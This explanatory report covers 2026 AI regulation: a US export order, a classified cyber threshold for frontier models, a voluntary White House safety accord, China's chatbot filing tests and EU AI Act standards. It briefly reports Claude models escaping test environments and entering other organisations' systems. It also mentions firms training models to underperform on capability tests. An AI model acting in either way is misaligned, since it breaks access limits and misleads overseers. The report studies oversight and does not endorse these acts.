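The government had published the statutes and regulations Lutnick cited, but it had not published what level of hacking ability or severity of bypass would trigger an order. The only "bar" an official mentioned afterwards was the one Mythos itself had set, which Anthropic could not have looked up beforehand. The AI industry had no agreed measure either. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability.

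A source close to the government gave Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" as a reason for the order. Unlike Fable 5's resistance to bypasses, this is not a property of the system that a laboratory can test. The source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. On that account, the same model with the same weakness could have stayed on sale if Anthropic had responded differently. A regulator can reasonably care whether a company repairs faults, but it needs to say beforehand which faults require repair and how quickly.

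To show equal treatment, the department would have to run the same tests on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and other leading models, with and without their safeguards. The four House members asked for these results. Without the results, outsiders cannot check the official claim that no other model was comparable to Mythos, though Anthropic's own description of Mythos supports it.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had just imposed the requirement. No independent reviewer could consider the order before it took effect, and the one lawsuit ended without a ruling. Amodei had argued days earlier that governments should be able to block dangerous models, provided the law guards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under the terms of 30 June, the Commerce Department alone decides whether Anthropic has kept its promises.

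## Classified thresholds and the White House accord

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for showing powerful new models to the government. The order relies on a classified test of the models' hacking ability. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which companies check their own safety controls and bring in outside auditors. The companies will largely write the accord's criteria themselves.

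### How a model becomes covered

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of the June order. Section 3 required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

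A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered. The NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model scored.

The benchmark measures a property of the system, its cyber abilities. It doesn't measure other dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. As the order describes it, the benchmark also doesn't measure safeguards, which officials and Anthropic were arguing about in June. Two models with equal hacking skills would both be covered, even if one refused nearly every dangerous request and the other refused none.

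The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has no role of its own in the order. The three agencies consult the department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

### Thirty days and the trusted partners

The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cites.

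The 30 days run before the model's release to "other trusted partners", not before its public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March. The government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest. If the partners have exclusive access for six weeks, the public gets the model on 12 April, 72 days after the government. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. It also doesn't require officials to reach a conclusion within the 30 days or let them stop the release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their launch plans.

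Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. Trump had critical infrastructure in mind, and elsewhere in the order he tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Early access is also worth money. If two security firms compete for the same customers and only one has the best flaw-finding model for six weeks, that firm can offer a service the other can't. Under the order, the developer and the government choose the partners together, but Trump set no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. Without criteria, a firm that officials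 leave out can't show that it qualified.

The government has a good reason to want a say in the choice, because officials had suspected one of Anthropic's earlier choices of having ties to China. Published criteria could exclude firms with such ties, and a firm that denied having them could then contest the accusation.

### One official sets and applies the threshold

The order is ambiguous about the NSA director's role. It requires the agencies to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models exceed it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both and argues that this concentrates authority without outside checks.

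Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks. A model called Birch solves 31 of them (62%), and a rival called Hazel solves 28 (56%). A threshold of 60% covers only Birch, 55% covers both, and 65% covers neither. An official who knows the scores before setting the threshold can therefore choose which companies the government asks for early access.

Officials were in roughly that position in the summer of 2026. By the August deadline they already knew a lot about Anthropic's Mythos models, and one of them had told Axios that no other model on the market was comparable. They may not have wanted to single out Anthropic, since a dangerous model is a natural guide for deciding what level of ability is dangerous. But nobody outside the government can tell whether they chose that level first and then found that Mythos exceeded it, or based it on Mythos.

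The director could also make an honest mistake. With 50 tasks, the standard error of Birch's score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Birch's true ability could easily be below the threshold, and the gap between Birch and Hazel could be chance. A separate body that applied the threshold might notice this and ask for more tasks, because it would have more reason to look for faults in the test than someone who helped design it.

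The NSA also has its own uses for models that find unknown software flaws, since it both spies on foreign networks and defends American ones. A lower threshold lets it see more models before anyone else. The order requires appropriate limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but leaves the agencies to define them.

The arrangement has advantages. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers, it can test against secret knowledge of real attacks, and a single decision-maker is quick. The director must also consult other officials, some of whom have technical staff, so the federation goes too far when it suggests that nobody with the right expertise could catch an error. But these officials all work for the same administration, and the director can overrule them.

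The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at MITRE. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the federation accepts that the extra step would take time.

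This would help catch technical errors and bias towards the companies. It would do less about political pressure from the government, because the Defense Department, which expelled Anthropic in March, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor would be safer from such pressure if another department appointed it for a fixed term.

### What secrecy protects

Publishing the benchmark could cause harm. If one task involves breaking into a copy of the control software used in power stations, attackers would learn that officials consider this software a likely way in. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores much less informative.

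Publishing only the pass mark is less dangerous but still carries risks. A company that knew the pass mark was 60% could stop improving a model's hacking skills at 59%, or train the model to do badly on the kinds of tasks the company expected in the test. Foreign spies could also use a public list of covered models to identify the ones most worth stealing.

Officials can keep a threshold classified without hiding everything else about the test. CAISI kept the questions of its private programming test secret but published the scores. The NSA could likewise publish the types of skill it tests, the number of tasks, its method for handling uncertain scores, and a procedure for requesting a second run. It could show the threshold to developers' staff who have security clearances. Officials could also deposit the threshold with an inspector general before testing a model, which would prove that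 nobody changed it afterwards.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the criteria used to choose trusted partners. An attacker would learn very little from a published rule that a partner must operate critical infrastructure and keep the model on secure computers. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function.

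### The scheme in practice

Officials began choosing partners before the threshold was due. In late June Lutnick listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it gave to officials. Lutnick wrote his list under export law, so Anthropic could not lawfully supply the model to anyone else. The June order, by contrast, describes joint selection of partners and gives Lutnick's department only a consultative role.

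The threshold is classified, so the public can't tell how high it is or which models have passed it. In October the Federation of American Scientists still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for partners.

Trump wrote that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. This gives companies only limited protection, because a later section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick could therefore require an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although he did contradict its promise of a voluntary scheme. Trump also stated that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

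Lawyers noticed early that the scheme might not stay optional. In the full title of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called it a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Skadden, another law firm, thought it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A company can decline to show the NSA a model, but after June it had to consider what the Commerce Department might do next.

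### Six signatures and four layers

The September accord covers a wider range of risks and involves no secret test. Trump signed it alongside the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Musk signed for xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed, so the White House now lists SpaceX as the signatory. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatory companies, although both develop AI models.

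The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to prefer the term "Super Intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but the term just means AI in what officials call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

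The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
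- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

Under the first layer, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models reaching the internet from test environments and entering other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

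The accord creates no new legal requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House published some after a meeting with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

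| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

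These commitments are easy to check, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not. They mostly cover preparation, and no date applies to the auditors' findings, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having examined a model. The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

The companies also have to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may accept the job without knowing what they will measure the controls against. An auditor hired that early can advise on the standards, but would then be applying rules it had helped to write.

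### What an audit would establish

Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. Suppose one company designs a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests, and it does. Another designs a filter to catch 99%, and it catches 97%. Only the first filter operates as intended, so someone who read only the auditors' conclusions would prefer the first company, although the second company's filter is far safer.

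A common minimum would solve this problem if it were high enough. If every filter had to catch 95%, the first company would fail and the second would pass. But the December commitment refers to minimum *internal* standards, which each company could write for itself.

The accord also lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", and the two can do quite different work. An evaluator might attack the model and count how often its safeguards fail, while an auditor might check that staff followed company procedures, such as filling in the right forms and holding the right meetings. Both are useful, but the evaluator's results would give outsiders a much better idea of whether the model is safe.

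The main terms of the audits remain partly undecided:

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the audit standard? | The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices | Whether all six will share one standard, and whether anyone outside will approve it |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Each company hires its own | What makes an auditor independent |
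| Who pays? | Presumably the company that hires the auditor | Whether the auditor may sell it other services |
| Who sees the report? | A committee of the company's board | Whether officials or the public will see any of it |
| What follows a failure? | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | How quickly, and what happens if the company refuses |

An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, as experience in other industries has shown. The board committee is supposed to counter this, and directors have reasons to want the truth, since an accident could cost shareholders a great deal. The committee is a weaker protection in a company whose founder controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

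Publishing audit results would help more than any other change. If the auditors published even a one-page summary in a common format, customers and rivals could compare companies and ask questions. Without it, the government may learn of a failure only if the company chooses to disclose it.

Criticism of these gaps can also be self-interested, since a firm that sells evaluations stands to gain if the government makes audits compulsory or more demanding. Such criticism can still be correct, and anyone can read the accord to check whether the terms are missing.

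### The bill blocked on the same day

On 29 September, while the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly but fails if a single senator objects. Warner's office said Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

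The Senate never voted on the bill, so one objection doesn't show that most senators opposed it. Nor does it show that the accord caused the bill to fail, because talks between the parties were already in trouble. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that morning, reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. But the accord gave opponents of legislation a new argument, because they could now point to the companies' safety commitments.

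### The case for voluntary terms

The stalled talks are also the best argument for the accord. The companies promised to have auditors about three months after signing, while Congress had not agreed on a text. Even GSA, which needed no new law, took from January to October to finish one contract clause.

Voluntary terms are also easier to change than a statute. Within weeks of the latest disclosures, the signatories could respond to models that break into other systems. A statute listing the dangers known in 2025 might have omitted this one, and adding it would have taken another vote. But the same flexibility lets a company lower its standards without anyone's approval when a competitor is about to overtake it.

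The companies also know things that officials don't, such as how they trained a model and which of their controls have failed before, so legislators would need their help to write sensible rules anyway. A year of audits could show which checks find real problems, and Congress could then require those and drop the rest. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving them legal force.

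### Rules for rivals, and the officials who watch

That possibility leads to one of the main objections, that six of the largest companies may be writing rules for competitors who took no part. Suppose a full set of audits costs $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20%. The start-up might also have no independent directors to put on a committee. If Congress copied the accord without adjusting it for company size, the signatories would gain protection from new rivals even if they had all acted in good faith. Rules based on a model's abilities, with simpler duties for small firms, would reduce this danger.

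The other main objection concerns the officials involved. The accord doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether companies comply. The closest thing to a supervisor is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the December dates with the companies.

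Several of its members have other business with the signatories. Emil Michael, a vice chair, wrote the Pentagon memorandum calling Anthropic hostile, and his department is still defending the exclusion in court. The Pentagon also has agreements with Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX for its classified networks. Bessent took the call from Amazon that preceded the export order. If Anthropic's auditor reports a fault, the company has to wonder whether an admission made for safety reasons will be used in a dispute about something else. A supplier seeking another Pentagon contract may be equally reluctant to admit a fault.

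Senior officials are useful on such a task force because companies take their calls, and an independent regulator would need a law that Congress has not passed. The task force has shown no sign so far of favouring anyone, since all six companies have the same commitments and dates. Unequal treatment is more likely later, when a company misses a deadline or an auditor finds a problem, because nobody has written down how officials should respond.

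## China's political content tests for chatbots

Much of what China tests public chatbots for is political. It publishes the pass marks, so a provider can look up how many test questions it needs, how many bad answers its model may give and how often the model may refuse. The US government keeps its threshold for covered frontier models classified.

### How a provider files a chatbot

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university develops or uses without offering them to the public. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues. It bans incitement to overthrow the socialist system,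 harm to the nation's image and threats to national unity. It also bans discrimination and protects privacy and intellectual property.

Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise society must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms. In practice this includes all typical public chatbots, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The provider applies through a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and must complete the filing before launch. An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration with the local office. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, officials can suspend the service.

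Providers had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives 611 for November 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 services on 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps. Many companies can evidently pass the tests, but these totals don't show how many failed or gave up.

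### What the test counts

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards set the numbers in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. Its successor is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main pass marks. Both list 31 risks:

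| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
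| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine | 20 |

The provider writes its own questions, updates them at least monthly and tests the model on random samples:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks in each check |
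| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly. It must not train on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The limit on refusals prevents a chatbot from passing by avoiding politics altogether, as The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* explained. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to discuss them acceptably.

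A model can reach the 90% mark even if it answers unacceptably on every question about three political risks: subversion, national security and image, and separatism. At the minimum of 50 questions each, these risks make up 150 of the 2,000 questions, or 7.5%, so the model would still score about 92.5% if all its other answers were acceptable. It would fail the refusal test, however, because the same three risks make up at least 12% of that test's questions and a model may fail to refuse only 5%.

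### A provider that falls just short

Suppose a provider called Lotus tests its chatbot. Human reviewers classify 918 of 1,000 answers as clean and software classifies 924 that way, so both checks pass. The model refuses 287 of the 300 forbidden questions, two more than the required 285. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 permitted questions, and the limit is 15. Under the 2025 standard, that one failure makes the whole assessment of the model's output non-compliant.

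Lotus's engineers loosen the filter. The model now passes the test on permitted questions, refusing only 13, but it fails the test on forbidden questions because it refuses only 282 of them, or 94%. To pass both tests, the engineers have to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

Lotus may also have failed by chance. The number of refusals in a sample of 300 can easily shift by about four, so the same model could pass on another random sample from the same bank.

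The 2024 document's written rules were more lenient. A provider in Lotus's position could report that it "partially met" the requirements and describe how it would meet the rest. It could hire an outside firm to run the assessment or do it itself, in which case the people in charge of the company, the assessment and its legal review had to sign the report.

### How much officials decide for themselves

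Experts disagree about whether filing is a formality or a form of licensing. ChinaTalk quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices, and the policy researcher Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. ChinaTalk's own research supports Sheehan's view for large models, because officials test these directly over several rounds, though little about that process is public.

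Officials have reportedly also asked for far more than the published minimums. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. About half of the questions to be refused were on political ideology and criticism of the party. The report relied on unnamed people. If they were right, a company that prepared only the published minimums had at most a tenth of the questions it needed.

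Local offices can also use their own judgement. AppInChina, a company that sells filing services, says in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that whether an app combining a filed model with its own document search needs full filing or registration can depend on local review. Shanghai had registered 211 services by August 2026 (TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026)). Lists of successful applicants would not show whether one office marked more harshly than another.

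Some of the wording is open-ended. One of the 31 risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", and models must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme". The 2025 standard also lets providers decide how many times a user can enter illegal or unhealthy content before the provider must act. Previously, providers had to act after three times in a row or five times in a day.

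The prefix GB/T means that the national standard is recommended, not compulsory. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But a company that needs the CAC's approval has a strong reason to follow the standard anyway.

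Officials keep checking chatbots' answers after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams auditing how models answered politically sensitive questions. It also quotes the CAC's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, during which companies such as 360 improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. The Interim Measures let users complain about a service, but don't give a provider an independent appeal if its filing fails.

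DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' engineers probably know better than newcomers what officials expect.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

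The Chinese models also made some serious errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The limit on refusals is supposed to discourage models from rejecting harmless questions like that one.

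The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the view that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference.

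In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more controlled design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi together refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those in an invented place. Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels.

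The four models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, compared with 41.7% of requests to express criticism of one. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated some criticism but suppressed collective action. Three of the models correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so mistaking it for organising does not explain why they refused it.

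The models refused political requests less often in Chinese than in English, but deflected them more often, for example by giving heavily qualified answers. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals would miss these deflections.

Neither study proves that the filing test caused these patterns. American models also refused 22.9% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. Training data is another possible explanation. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Examples include GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose American developers did not build them to pass China's test (Osmonbekov, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, 2026).

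The developer's intended market may also matter. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at international users. The difference may arise because companies are adapting to regulators or to customers.

### The authorities' case and its critics

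Chinese officials present the rules as ordinary consumer protection and support for industry. In an official question-and-answer document, the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, they cite false information, privacy violations, weak data security and discrimination, and promise to give development and security equal weight. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), an article in a state newspaper, also cites the danger of fraud.

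Much of the standard is consistent with consumer protection. Of the 31 risks it lists, 23 fall outside the group on socialist values, and many governments would recognise them as harms. Providers must let users opt out of having their inputs used for training. The 2024 document also told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help to create biological weapons. But the standard also requires models to avoid harming the national image, which is not needed to protect consumers.

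Outside critics focus on the political content. The investigation *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots and found that they repeated the government's approved rhetoric when asked about one-party rule or the current leadership. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a separate benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts from a state research institute as part of a wider censorship effort. Pan and Xu worry that people may not notice this censorship because a chatbot, unlike a blocked website, usually gives some reply.

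### Predictable without being neutral

On paper, China's test does well on three of the four questions. The government publishes the criterion, the test measures what the model produces, and the same pass marks apply to every provider. But secret demands for extra questions undermine the published criterion, and the lack of an independent appeal is a serious gap. Even if the CAC fixed both problems and an honest laboratory counted Lotus's refusals perfectly, the political part of the test would still only measure how well Lotus censors, and so would enforce the ruling party's views.

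Predictability and political neutrality therefore protect different people. Predictability mainly protects the provider. If Lotus refuses 290 forbidden questions and only ten permitted ones, an official who dislikes its founder will find it harder to fail the model. Neutrality protects the user who wants to know who Liu Xiaobo was, and fair marking does not help that user. A clear pass mark may even make censorship more effective, because companies know what to build.

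Vague rules can also be worse for users. A company that doesn't know where the limits are may block everything close to them, and China's 5% cap at least gives it a reason not to. The American neutrality rule has the opposite weakness because it aims for neutrality but sets no score that a model must reach. The two governments also disagree about which answers are biased, so an answer that helps a model pass China's filing could count against it in CAISI's test for party narratives.

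Chinese citizens who object to the test's political content cannot vote the Communist Party out, and leading Chinese models often refuse to help them organise even a lawful petition.

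## The EU AI Act's standards under political pressure

The European Union's AI Act leaves the detailed tests for risky AI systems to private standards bodies, while in China a state committee sets the passing scores for chatbots. By 2026 most of the European standards were late, and in July the EU postponed the rules that depended on them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stayed on schedule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is now deciding whether to use these rules against OpenAI and Anthropic.

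### From the law to a test

The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these help decide who gets a job or a loan, and others keep products such as lifts and medical devices safe. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which lawmakers did not specify.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects on which the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply such details. Once these bodies publish a standard, Commission officials check it against the Act. If they approve, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule called the presumption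 of conformity.

Suppose a company called Maple sells software that ranks job applicants. A standard on accuracy might specify how Maple should choose test cases and report errors separately for men and women. If Maple follows the standard, its software is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that the software is inaccurate. The standard is voluntary, but if Maple ignores it, Maple has to show by its own methods that the software's accuracy is appropriate. Most companies will probably follow the standard, so the people who write it largely decide what "appropriate" means.

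Maple would also carry out its own conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the requirements. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

### Who writes and approves the standards

In 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards bodies. A presentation to the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, describes a task group meant to help all interested parties take part.

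The national bodies comment and vote on a draft during the Enquiry stage, and normally vote again on the final text. A text passes if at least 55% of the voting bodies support it and those bodies represent at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. If 30 bodies vote, 17 can pass a text unless the 13 opponents represent more than 35% of that population.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as "European Counsellors" but do not draft the standards. Since the Commission later decides whether a standard carries the presumption of conformity, drafters have good reason to listen to them. Officials can use this influence to keep a standard faithful to the law, but they could also use it to make one more lenient, and few outsiders would notice.

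### Why the drafts ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, 14 months before the final Act appeared, and wanted them by April 2025. That gave the committee less than two years. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

The committee also could not simply copy international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps organisations manage their AI, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one.

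After the committee missed the deadline, the Commission made a second request. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that did well in the Enquiry and to deal with any comments in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called the measure "exceptional and temporary". The law firm CMS reported that critics thought the compressed steps and a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus, and that some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. National bodies can still reject a bad draft in the Enquiry, but a consumer group that finds a gap at that stage may have to wait for the next version to have it fixed.

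The first standard to earn the presumption, EN 18286, covers a provider's quality management. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Other standards are far behind. A draft on logging entered the Enquiry in May 2026, 15 months after its due date, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027.

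### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is public, unlike the classified American one, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

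Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By the time the duties began that August, the main developers had responded as follows:

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others |
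| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |

Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories can point to the code to show compliance, but they get no presumption of conformity.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

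### The campaign for a delay

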